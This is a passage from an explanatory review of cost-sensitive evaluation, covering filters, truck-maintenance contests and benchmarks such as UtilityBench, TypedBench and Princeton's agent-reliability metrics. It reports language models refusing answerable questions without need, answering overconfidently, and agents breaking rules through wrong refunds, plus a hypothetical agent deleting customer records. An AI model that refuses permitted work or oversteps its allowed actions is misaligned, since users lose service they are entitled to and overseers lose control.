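| 1 to 86 | Filter B |
| More than 86 | Block everything |

Filter A is more expensive than blocking everything once a missed attack costs more than about 22 false alarms. Drummond and Holte found that researchers can easily overlook such limits. They approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of training methods, which used cost ratios up to 10:1. At 5:1 and 10:1, the resulting classifiers did worse than putting every case in the same class. The graph shows only relative costs, so a company cannot use it to calculate how much money it would lose.

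Medical researchers often use decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This means a threshold of 10%, and treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The score is called net benefit:

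$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here TP is the number of correct alarms, FP is the number of false alarms and N is the number of cases. At the email threshold of 1/21, filter B has a net benefit of 0.088, filter A has 0.0595 and blocking everything has 0.055. Ranking the three options by cost gives the same order, though the units differ. A net benefit of 0.088 is equivalent to catching 88 attacks per 1,000 emails with no false alarms.

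A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. In Vickers and colleagues' hypothetical biopsy study, using a prediction model was the best option except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where offering everyone a biopsy was better. They stopped the curve at 20% because they thought no one could reasonably demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

### Two truck challenges

The truck maker Scania supplied the data for a 2016 competition that ranked entrants by cost. They had to predict which trucks had a failing component in the air pressure system, used for braking and changing gear. An unnecessary workshop check cost 10 and a missed fault cost 500. According to Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017), the top three entries had these results on 16,000 test cases:

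| Place | Unnecessary checks | Missed faults | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 542 | 9 | 551 | 9,920 |
| Second | 490 | 12 | 502 | 10,900 |
| Third | 398 | 15 | 413 | 11,480 |

The winner made the most errors, and ranking by accuracy would have reversed the order. The ranking depends on the costs. If a missed fault cost less than 24 unnecessary checks, rather than as much as 50, the third entry would have beaten the first. The ranking also depends on very few trucks, because two more missed faults would have put the winner in second place.

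A second competition, in 2024, had five classes, from trucks with no failure in sight to those about to fail. *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024) explains that company experts suggested the costs, which cover everything from an unnecessary replacement to a breakdown by the road. Calling a healthy truck unhealthy costs between 7 and 10, while calling a failing truck healthy costs between 200 and 500. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, report the full results of a newer model on the 5,045 test trucks, which make it possible to compare the model with two trivial strategies:

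| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "healthy" | 97.2% | 56,100 |
| Always predict "about to fail" | 1.2% | 49,671 |
| Dimidov and colleagues' model | 35.8% | 37,733 |

The model's cost is 24% lower than that of flagging every truck, even though its accuracy is poor. An earlier entry, described in *Towards Contextual, Cost-Efficient Predictive Maintenance in Heavy-Duty Trucks* (Carpentier, De Temmerman and Verbeke, 2024), had the same cost as flagging every truck, 49,671. The paper reports that its best model ended up always predicting the most urgent class.

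Dimidov and colleagues' model also flags 64% of the healthy trucks, and these false alarms account for 82% of its cost. If false alarms cost 60% more than the experts assumed, the same predictions would cost more than ignoring every warning. A developer could retrain the model for the new costs, but the published score depends on the accuracy of the experts' estimates.

### When nobody agrees on the costs

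Critics can object that a company rarely knows what a missed attack costs, that the cost varies between attacks, and that departments may disagree about it. An accuracy score at least does not require anyone to guess that cost.

For systems that guide decisions, Vickers and colleagues rightly argue that nobody can use a predicted risk of 40% to decide anything unless someone can say whether that risk is high or low. Every threshold implies a ratio between the costs of false positives and false negatives, even if it was chosen without discussing costs.

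When costs vary by case, the threshold can vary too. Elkan gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. The bank can set these thresholds only if it knows the payment amounts. Elkan (2001) points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* that in many other fields, a system has to estimate each case's costs as well as its probabilities.

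Teams don't always need to agree on the cost of an error to choose the same filter. If the security team considers a missed attack as bad as 50 false alarms and the sales team considers it as bad as 5, both should choose filter B, which has the lowest cost for any value between 1 and 86. They would still disagree about the best threshold.

If the answer does change within the disputed range, the company can average over the range. Drummond and Holte show how to do this with any weighting of the possible costs and base rates. They also quote Niall Adams and David Hand, who object to averaging over all possible cost ratios because including ratios that favour one system is worthless when the company already knows that its true ratio favours the other. The range should therefore cover only plausible values.

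Flores and colleagues developed a version for hospitals, where the share of patients with a disease can vary widely. It works as follows:

1. Experts set the relative cost of the two errors, along with a lower and an upper limit for the base rate.
2. For each base rate in the range, the evaluator adjusts the model's probabilities to fit it and applies the threshold.
3. The score is the average net benefit over the range, and a formula gives it directly from the model's predictions.

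The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the base rate, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half the weight therefore goes to base rates below 1 in 1,000. This is reasonable when experts are unsure even of the order of magnitude, but it can decide the result. The table gives the average cost per 1,000 emails for filters A and B, with a missed attack at 20 and each filter's error rates held fixed:

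| Range of base rates | Weighting | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 2% | Even in log odds | 41 | 52 |
| 0.01% to 2% | Even in percentage points | 91 | 64 |
| 0.01% to 10% | Even in log odds | 131 | 74 |

Filter A is cheaper only when less than about 0.55% of mail is phishing. Weighting by log odds puts most of the first range below that point, so A has the lower average cost. Changing either the weighting or the upper limit gives B the lower average cost. A company that reports such an average should state the weighting and the upper limit it used, and check whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking.

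The method also assumes label shift, so if phishing increases because attackers have found a new trick, the old error rates no longer apply. It averages over base rates at a fixed cost ratio, so it does not resolve a dispute about costs. Flores and colleagues say that including uncertain costs makes the formulas hard to interpret and slow to compute. It is simpler to repeat the calculation for each cost ratio that someone in the dispute defends.

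Flores and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. The model ranked African American patients by risk noticeably better than it ranked white patients. Yet its average accuracy over the range of base rates was lower for African American patients, because its probabilities for them were badly calibrated. The method expresses the effects of ranking and calibration in the same units, so a hospital can see which matters more. The public sample was too small to tell whether these differences between the groups hold in the full dataset.

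### Equal averages, different worst cases

Expected cost treats a steady series of small losses the same as a rare disaster with the same average. Suppose two new filters, E and F, have these weekly costs:

| | Filter E | Filter F |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 99 weeks out of 100 | 240 | 140 |
| Cost in the remaining week | 240 | 10,140 |
| Average cost | 240 | 240 |
| Average cost in the worst 5% of weeks | 240 | 2,140 |

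Filter F might have a blind spot that attackers rarely find, but once they do, every employee receives the same email and the filter misses every copy. The danger of such rare, large losses is called tail risk. One way to measure it is the average loss over the worst 5% of weeks, known as the expected shortfall or conditional value at risk.

A large company that can absorb a loss of 10,140 may have no reason to prefer E, but a small one that the loss would bankrupt should choose E even if E's average cost is somewhat higher. Changing the cost matrix would not fully capture this difference. The matrix assigns a fixed cost to every missed attack, so 500 misses in one week count the same as 500 spread over several years.

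Tail risk is also hard to detect in a test. If the weeks are independent, a 20-week trial of filter F has an 82% chance of including no bad week, in which case F would look better than E. Over a year of use, the chance of at least one bad week is 41%. Testers can look for the blind spot directly, for example by sending many variations of one attack and checking whether the filter misses them all.

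### The price of running a model

In some benchmarks, "cost" means the money or computing time a system needs to produce its answers. This is separate from the cost of its errors, and a system can have a low cost of one kind and a high cost of the other. A company can add the two if it puts them in the same units.

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed attack as 20, filter B's errors cost 570 less than filter A's per 1,000 emails, or 0.57 less per email. If a false alarm costs the company $5 in lost time, B is the better choice as long as it costs less than $2.85 more per email to run. If a missed attack counted as 2 instead of 20, the errors per 1,000 emails would cost 90 for A and 60 for B, and B would be worth at most 15 cents more per email.

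## Whether language models act on the cost of error

A company can apply a cost matrix to a filter without changing the filter, because the filter outputs a probability and ordinary software compares it with a threshold. When a language model answers questions, the choice between answering and declining usually happens inside the model, and the user sees no probability. Researchers have begun to test whether models become more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

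### UtilityBench: four outcomes and their costs

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, put 15,000 questions to 20 language models. Half of the questions have an answer and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline, for instance because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Asking for clarification also counts as declining. Each response has a utility, a number for how good or bad its result is:

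| | The question has an answer | The question calls for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −C_R | +1 |

L is the cost of a wrong answer to that question. $C_R$ is the cost of an unnecessary refusal, which sends the user to customer support or another system. In the main results, $C_R$ is 2 for every question.

No records exist of the harm done by wrong answers to these questions, so language models estimated it:

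1. A judge model receives four questions and imagines that an ordinary adult relies on a wrong answer to each. It picks the question with the worst consequences and the one with the mildest.
2. Two models judge each of 18,750 such groups. If they disagree, a third model judges the group, and two more do so if there is still no majority.
3. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into scores, gives each question a severity score η.
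4. The cost is $L=2\exp(\eta-\text{median}\,\eta)$, so the median question costs 2.

The resulting costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12. A question about treating a woman's hand tremors, with no diagnosis given, has a cost of 14.56, while one about the body symmetry of an obscure organism has a cost of 0.91.

### When a model should answer

If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected utility is $p-(1-p)L$. Refusing an answerable question has a utility of $-C_R$. The model should therefore answer when:

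$$p\ge\frac{L-C_R}{1+L}$$

With L = 20 and $C_R$ = 2, the threshold is 18/21, or about 0.86. For the question with the highest cost, it is 0.97. Half of the questions have a cost of 2 or less, and for these the threshold is zero or below, so even a blind guess is at least as good as a refusal.

The rule assumes that the question has an answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a question with L = 20 calls for refusal. Refusing then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7, so answering is better only if the overall chance of being correct is at least 87%. Because any answer is wrong when the question calls for refusal, the model would have to be 97% sure of its answer, assuming one exists.

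### How UtilityAUC works

UtilityAUC also accounts for whether a system gives its better answers higher confidence scores. The tester replaces every response with a refusal and calculates the average utility, then restores the model's responses one at a time, from highest confidence to lowest, and recalculates the average after each. These averages form a curve, and UtilityAUC is the area under it, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result on those questions and 1 is the best.

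Suppose a model answers two answerable questions, the first with a cost of 2 and the second with a cost of 20. It gets the first right and the second wrong.

| System | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|
| Higher score for the right answer | 0.68 |
| Same score for both answers | 0.36 |
| Higher score for the wrong answer | 0.05 |
| Refuses both questions | 0.82 |

The first three systems give identical answers. An ordinary risk-coverage curve would also distinguish them, but it would count a wrong answer with a penalty of 20 the same as one with a penalty of 2. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems can have the same accuracy and area under the risk-coverage curve but different UtilityAUC scores.

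### Results for 20 models

All the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, with an instruction to answer only if the information was sufficient and they were confident. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the lowest, at 0.6352. The table shows three of the models, with the outcomes per 100 questions calculated from the published rates:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
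|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 74.97% | 60.83% | 61.72% |
| Correct answers | 37.5 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| Correct refusals | 31.2 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 11.2 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Answers where refusal was right | 18.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Unnecessary refusals | 1.3 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| UtilityAUC | 0.7298 | 0.7346 | 0.8232 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than the older GPT-5 but scored slightly lower. On the answerable half of the questions, it gave more correct answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer refusals. It lost this lead on the other half, where it answered nearly twice as many questions as GPT-5 when it should have declined.

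Extended reasoning had a similar effect. Lei and colleagues switched it on for four models:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct refusals, where needed | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high setting) | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
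| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

Every model solved more problems and declined fewer of the questions it should have declined. Only Luna's UtilityAUC clearly improved.

### What the ranking measures

The models were not given the costs, and the standard instruction did not mention consequences. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how readily each model refuses, regardless of the costs. A comparison of Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash by subject supports this. Losses from unnecessary refusals did not increase comparably in subjects with higher average costs, which suggests that neither model was much more cautious in those subjects.

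Lei and colleagues also told four models to assess the consequences of an error before answering. Compared with no extra instruction, this raised UtilityAUC from 0.606 to 0.749 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 0.621 to 0.724 for MiMo V2.5, but Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna gained about 0.01 or less. The standard instruction worked better for three of the four models.

The ranking also depends on the even split between answerable questions and questions that call for refusal. If every error cost the average of 5.12, GPT-5.6 Sol would have a higher average utility than GPT-5 whenever fewer than about a third of questions called for refusal. A company whose customers mostly ask answerable questions might reasonably prefer Sol.

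Lei and colleagues do not report a score for a system that refuses everything, but their figures allow an estimate. Such a system would earn +1 on half the questions and −2 on the other half, for an average utility of −0.5. The published mean and median costs imply that its UtilityAUC would be between 0.70 and 0.83. If the logarithms of the costs follow the same normal distribution in both halves, it would be about 0.79, which is higher than 17 of the 20 models and would make a score of 0.73 worse than refusing everything. The comparison is easier to check for average utility. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong or unsupported answer to 30% of the questions, and if those errors cost more than 3.9 on average, refusing everything would have been better.

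The main results use a score of 1 for any answer and 0 for any refusal, so all of a model's answers tie. On a sample of 3,000 questions, using the models' stated confidence instead raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07. This increase is several times the 0.005 gap between Sol and GPT-5, so using stated confidence could change their order.

The cost of an unnecessary refusal, $C_R$, affects the ranking less, at least near the chosen value. Lei and colleagues recalculated the ranking with $C_R$ between 0 and 64. The ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4, more clearly from 8, and substantially from 16, where models that answer more readily moved up.

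To check the models' judgments of cost, 25 master's and doctoral students compared 1,500 of the questions in the same way. Their ranking correlated with the models' ranking at 0.71. The agreement also held among questions from the same source, so it did not come only from broad categories, such as medicine being riskier than trivia.

This supports the order of the costs but not their size. In a Bradley–Terry model, if judges pick question A over question B three times out of four, A gets three times B's cost. If they pick A 99 times out of 100, it gets 99 times B's cost, even if everyone thinks A is only slightly worse. The scale reflects how consistently judges agree on an order, so a cost of 20 doesn't mean $20 or ten times the harm of a cost of 2.

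### Telling models what errors cost

A more direct test is to tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer and see whether its behaviour changes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models answered almost everything at every penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields.

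When ordinary code applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence, scores on that exam improved considerably. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. Their stated confidence was far too high, so even the right threshold could not fully fix their decisions.

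Models can also ask for help when doing so is certain to lower their score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), all seven models in the main experiment sometimes consulted an expert even when a correct answer from the expert would score lower than a wrong answer of their own.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, examined whether models at least move in the right direction. Four models labelled the diabetes risk of 768 patients as high or low. The instructions gave one of 11 cost ratios, from a missed case being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse, in three different wordings. A model had to pass two tests:

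- Raising the relative cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 had to move its output towards "high", and raising the relative cost of a false alarm from 2 to 20 had to move it towards "low".
- The output had to follow the right order across the ratios in between.

Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only two passed both tests, and these were the two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with the original wording. For the Llama model, raising the cost of a missed case shifted the output in the right direction for 99.9% of patients, and raising the cost of a false alarm did so for 78.6%. Both models failed with the other two wordings, which had the same meaning. In most of the failures, raising the cost shifted the output in the same direction whichever error it applied to.

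Liu and colleagues recovered both the patient's risk and which error was worse from the models' internal activity. The models therefore had the relevant information but did not reliably combine it. The result may not apply to current systems, because all four models are old and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. The tests also checked only direction and order, not whether the threshold moved by the right amount.

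Newer models did better in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,248 variations of medical cases. Each model estimated the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, made a recommendation. The researchers calculated the cost ratio that best explained each model's recommendations, given its probabilities, and compared it with the ratio in the instructions. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely even with minimal reasoning, as did DeepSeek models with reasoning on. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the stated ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but too little when the ratio was extreme.

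With no stated costs, the cost ratio implied by the models' decisions varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that leaves the costs out of its instructions therefore accepts a trade-off it has not chosen. Asking the model which costs it uses may not help, because all the models tested in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had trouble describing the ratios their own decisions implied.

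### Wrong probabilities and misapplied costs

A model can make a costly decision because it estimates the risk poorly or because it fails to apply the costs to its estimate. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that can arise when a model is told the costs. The researchers first asked a model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence along with the cost of each error, and asked for a probability and a decision.

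Suppose unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The model should offer support if the student's probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. If its estimate falls from 30% to 5% once it is given the costs, they have distorted the estimate. If the estimate stays at 30% but the model withholds support, it has misapplied the costs.

Six small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters according to their names, made two kinds of mistake in a test of 200 cases from 20 datasets. The test used five pairs of costs and presented them in eight ways, including as insurance, bets and trades. Without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. The probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than repeat runs would explain. Written reasoning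 reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for the three most consistent models.

The researchers then trained each model on its own original probabilities and the decisions that followed from them. Without written reasoning, contradictions became less common for every model, including on datasets left out of training. When training left out a whole type of cost presentation, 16% to 43% of decisions on that type were still contradictory. With written reasoning, three of the models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases on familiar presentations, but on unfamiliar types, three models did worse than before training.

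Another test replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Without both costs, the probability does not determine a decision, so the model should identify what is missing and decline to decide. Untrained models that answered directly classified 11% to 43% of cases correctly. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five. For five of the six, the best arrangement used one trained model to check that both costs were present and another to decide. Its combined accuracy was between 88% and 99%.

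Training a model to follow its own probabilities does not make them correct, so its decisions can be consistent and still costly. The same problem arises when software makes the decision from the model's probability. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that return a score instead of text, for tasks such as blocking harmful messages. They set a limit on the share of harmful messages among those let through. Simple ways of choosing the score threshold exceeded this limit in about half of the settings, while a method that certified the threshold on separate labelled data exceeded it in 7.8%.

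### From judged severity to money

UtilityAUC cannot be converted into a financial loss, because its error costs are not amounts of money and it averages over many levels of coverage, while a company uses only one. To estimate its loss, a company needs four figures from its own operations: the number of cases, the share of each type, the actual loss from each error, and how often someone corrects an error in time.

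$$\text{Annual loss}=N\sum_k \pi_k\,e_k\,[(1-r_k)\,\ell_k+r_k\,f_k]$$

$N$ is the number of cases a year, $\pi_k$ is the share of type k, and $e_k$ is the error rate for that type. An uncorrected error costs $\ell_k$. A share $r_k$ of errors is corrected in time, at a cost of $f_k$ each.

The shares cannot come from a benchmark that sets them by design, such as UtilityBench, where refusals are set at half. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) warns of the same problem in medical studies that recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people. The error rates should also come from the company's own cases, since exam questions may be much harder or easier than those cases.

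Estimates of the real loss from an error can be rough. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) divide an average malpractice payment of $500,000 by an estimated 1,500 diagnostic errors per claim to get $333 per error, but elsewhere in the same calculation they put the figure at about $1,000. Neither figure includes harm to patients who never sue. As with disputed cost ratios, Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the comparison over a range of prices per error.

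Even rough estimates of what errors cost can change a decision. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a model predicted which of 1,409 telephone customers would leave. Lowering the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.04 cut the estimated cost of its errors from $311,496 to $59,300, although its F1 score also fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

For a language model, suppose an insurer's assistant receives 100,000 questions a year, of which 10% are about whether a policy covers a particular loss:

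| | Wrong answers, routine questions | Wrong answers, coverage questions | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Loss per uncorrected error | $5 | $2,000 | $6 |
| Share corrected in time | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Cost of a correction | $2 | $50 | None |
| Annual loss | $6,300 | $132,000 | $24,000 |

The total is $162,300, and 300 wrong answers about coverage account for most of it. If staff corrected only 60% of those in time, the total would rise to $279,300, even though the assistant's answers and any benchmark score based on them would stay the same.

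## Suites that measure several of these properties together

Results from separate studies are hard to combine because each study uses its own models and questions. A suite avoids this by running several kinds of tests on the same systems. BenchDrift focuses on wording, and UtilityBench on the cost of answering or refusing. Three other suites are broader. TypedBench tests models that return probabilities, a suite from Princeton University tests agents, and CLEAR tests agents that do office work.

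### TypedBench: probabilities without text

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six "System One" models. Each model receives a document, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. The answers can be up to 255 options, levels on a scale, or yes and no. Ordinary software then acts on the probabilities, and much depends on them because the model writes no reasons that a person could check.

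The six models were Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI runs on its own servers, two versions of an encoder called Laya, and three sizes of a decoder called Kev. Seven programs write the test items, which include support tickets, emails and server logs. The programs also work out the correct answers from a rule that the question states in full. For support tickets, the rule gives a priority from 0 to 4:

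1. Start with 0 for a question or comment, 1 for a request, or 2 if the customer can't use the product or money is at stake.
2. Add 1 if the customer is angry.
3. Add 1 if the customer has a gold or enterprise account.

In one item, an angry enterprise customer who can still log in asks for a new email address on the account, so the priority is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Freshly generated items cannot have appeared in a model's training data, and nobody has to label them by hand. But the texts come from templates and are more uniform than real messages. A small classifier trained on other items from the same programs answered every ticket and phishing question correctly.

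The nine groups of tests cover calibration, rewording, long inputs and option lists, noisy or incomplete items, several questions asked at once, severity scales, negation, passing doubtful cases to a second model, and the cost of decisions. Many tests compare an item with a copy that differs in one respect, such as being in capital letters, containing an irrelevant sentence or lacking the right option. Running all the tests on Jev cost about $5.

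### Rewording the rule

The ticket-priority question separated the models best. Sharma and colleagues reworded its rule in five other ways without changing its meaning. Always giving the most common priority would be right 33.8% of the time.

| Model | Median accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy | Range in points | Rate at which the top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.4% | 70.8% to 94.6% | 24 | 21% |
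| Kev 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% to 66.0% | 18 | 34% |
| Kev 4B | 44.6% | 38.2% to 52.8% | 15 | 29% |
| Kev 0.8B | 28.2% | 23.6% to 35.8% | 12 | 35% |
| Laya, English | 34.3% | 22.0% to 37.2% | 15 | 40% |
| Laya, typed decisions | 38.3% | 34.7% to 41.2% | 7 | 29% |

Jev is sensitive to wording, as Sharma and colleagues conclude from the 24-point range, but it changed its answers less often than the other five models. As in the BenchDrift study, the strongest model had the most correct answers that could become wrong, so its changes affected its accuracy more. The last column is more useful to a company that wants the steadiest answers, while the range is more useful to one about to settle on a single wording.

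These results also avoid Hua and colleagues' objection to studies of rewording. The models return probabilities for listed options, so a marking program has no free text to misread.

### Jev's confidence

Sharma and colleagues compare each expected calibration error (ECE) with its noise floor. To calculate the floor, they keep the model's stated confidences, randomly draw right and wrong outcomes as if every confidence were exactly correct, and average the ECE over 200 such draws. Jev's ECE was 2.2 times the floor for ticket priority and 4.3 times for phishing. In both cases Jev was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. It was still the best of the six models, or tied for best, at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones on every question in the main calibration test.

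Jev did much worse when the information was missing. Without the customer's account type, two priority levels fit a ticket equally well, so a calibrated model should divide its probability between them. Jev gave one level 89% on average. A model can therefore be underconfident on answerable questions and overconfident on unanswerable ones, and a single correction for the whole model would not fix both.

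### When probabilities cost more than the top answer

Software can act on a model's most probable answer, or it can use all the probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. In the phishing test, as in the example of filters A and B, a missed attack cost as much as 20 false alarms. The second method therefore flags any email with a phishing probability above 4.8%.

| Cost per 10,000 emails | Using the top answer | Using the probabilities |
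|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3,200 | 4,820 |
| Laya, English | 49,240 | 3,820 |

Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a phishing probability above 4.8%, so the second method flagged 498 of the 500 emails. Flagging all 500 would have cost only slightly more, at 4,860. The extra cost of 1,620 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a saving of 820 to an extra cost of 3,740. The interval is wide because the top answers contained only eight errors, and each missed attack adds 400 to the total. The published accuracy and cost imply that all eight errors were missed attacks. On 3,000 new emails the extra cost was similar, at 1,540, but it came from a single email template.

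About 51% of the test emails were phishing, which makes the second method look better than it would in most companies. If 10% were phishing and the model treated each kind of email as before, using the top answers would cost about 620 and using the probabilities about 8,900. Rescaling the probabilities could remove much of this loss. The best temperature for Jev on this question was 0.21, which would turn a stated risk of 10% into about 0.003%.

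For the English version of Laya, using the probabilities saved 45,420. But its top answers were so poor that flagging every email would have saved 44,380, so the probabilities accounted for about 1,040 of the saving.

The evidence against using Jev's raw probabilities is stronger for ticket priority, where each level too low costs 2 and each level too high costs 1. Acting on the probabilities raised the cost from 1,080 to 2,300 per 10,000 tickets, and the interval for the difference excludes zero even after allowing for similar tickets from the same template. Suppose a model gives 60% to the correct level and 40% to the next one up. The expected cost is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for keeping the correct level and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for moving up, so the software moves the ticket to the wrong level. With a more confident model that had the same top answer, the ticket would have stayed at the correct level.

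### Other weaknesses of the six models

Capital letters lowered Jev's accuracy by at most 6 points on any ticket question, but lowered the accuracy of Laya's English version by 30.5 points on choosing the right department. When the share of angry customers rose from 20% to 80%, Jev still recognised anger perfectly, while the same version of Laya fell from 92% to 60%. Jev did worst when the right department was missing from the list. It chose "none of the above" only 56% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% for the others.

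Both versions of Laya were close to zero accuracy before the list reached 100 options. The two larger Kev models stayed almost perfectly accurate but took several seconds to answer. The best choice of model therefore depends on the job.

### Princeton's twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that other researchers had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the team paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail at random, or changed details such as field names and date formats.

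| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs follow the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much time and money vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal accuracy |
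| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the ECE |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a success had higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
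| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks with a violation |

For outcome consistency, p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. The score for the task is:

$$(2p-1)^2$$

An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Five successes or five failures would score 1, and two or three successes would score 0.04. If two agents both have 60% accuracy, one that always solves the same 60% of the tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task in three of five runs scores 0.04. The first is much easier to work with because a company can find out which tasks not to give it.

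This metric also has a noise floor. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.20 on average, even though its true score is 0.

### What improved between 2024 and 2026

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and the separate metrics moved quite differently:

- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, although overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench.
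- Newer models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong refund or charge.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents usually chose similar types of action in each run but varied the order.
- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, with large differences between models.

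Better calibration without better discrimination has limited use, because users still can't tell which tasks need checking.

These trends come from a narrow set of tests. On τ-bench, a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points. The team tested only one agent design per benchmark, and GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the rule violations.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. For predictability, it uses only the Brier score, which also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.75, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% gets 0.95, although both are perfectly calibrated. The overall score therefore depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend.

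Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the severity of a task's worst violation is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that wrongly deletes customer records in 1% of its tasks, with a severity of 1, would have a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, these deletions would lower the total by only 0.0025, and an increase of 0.01 in consistency would offset that loss. They instead treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

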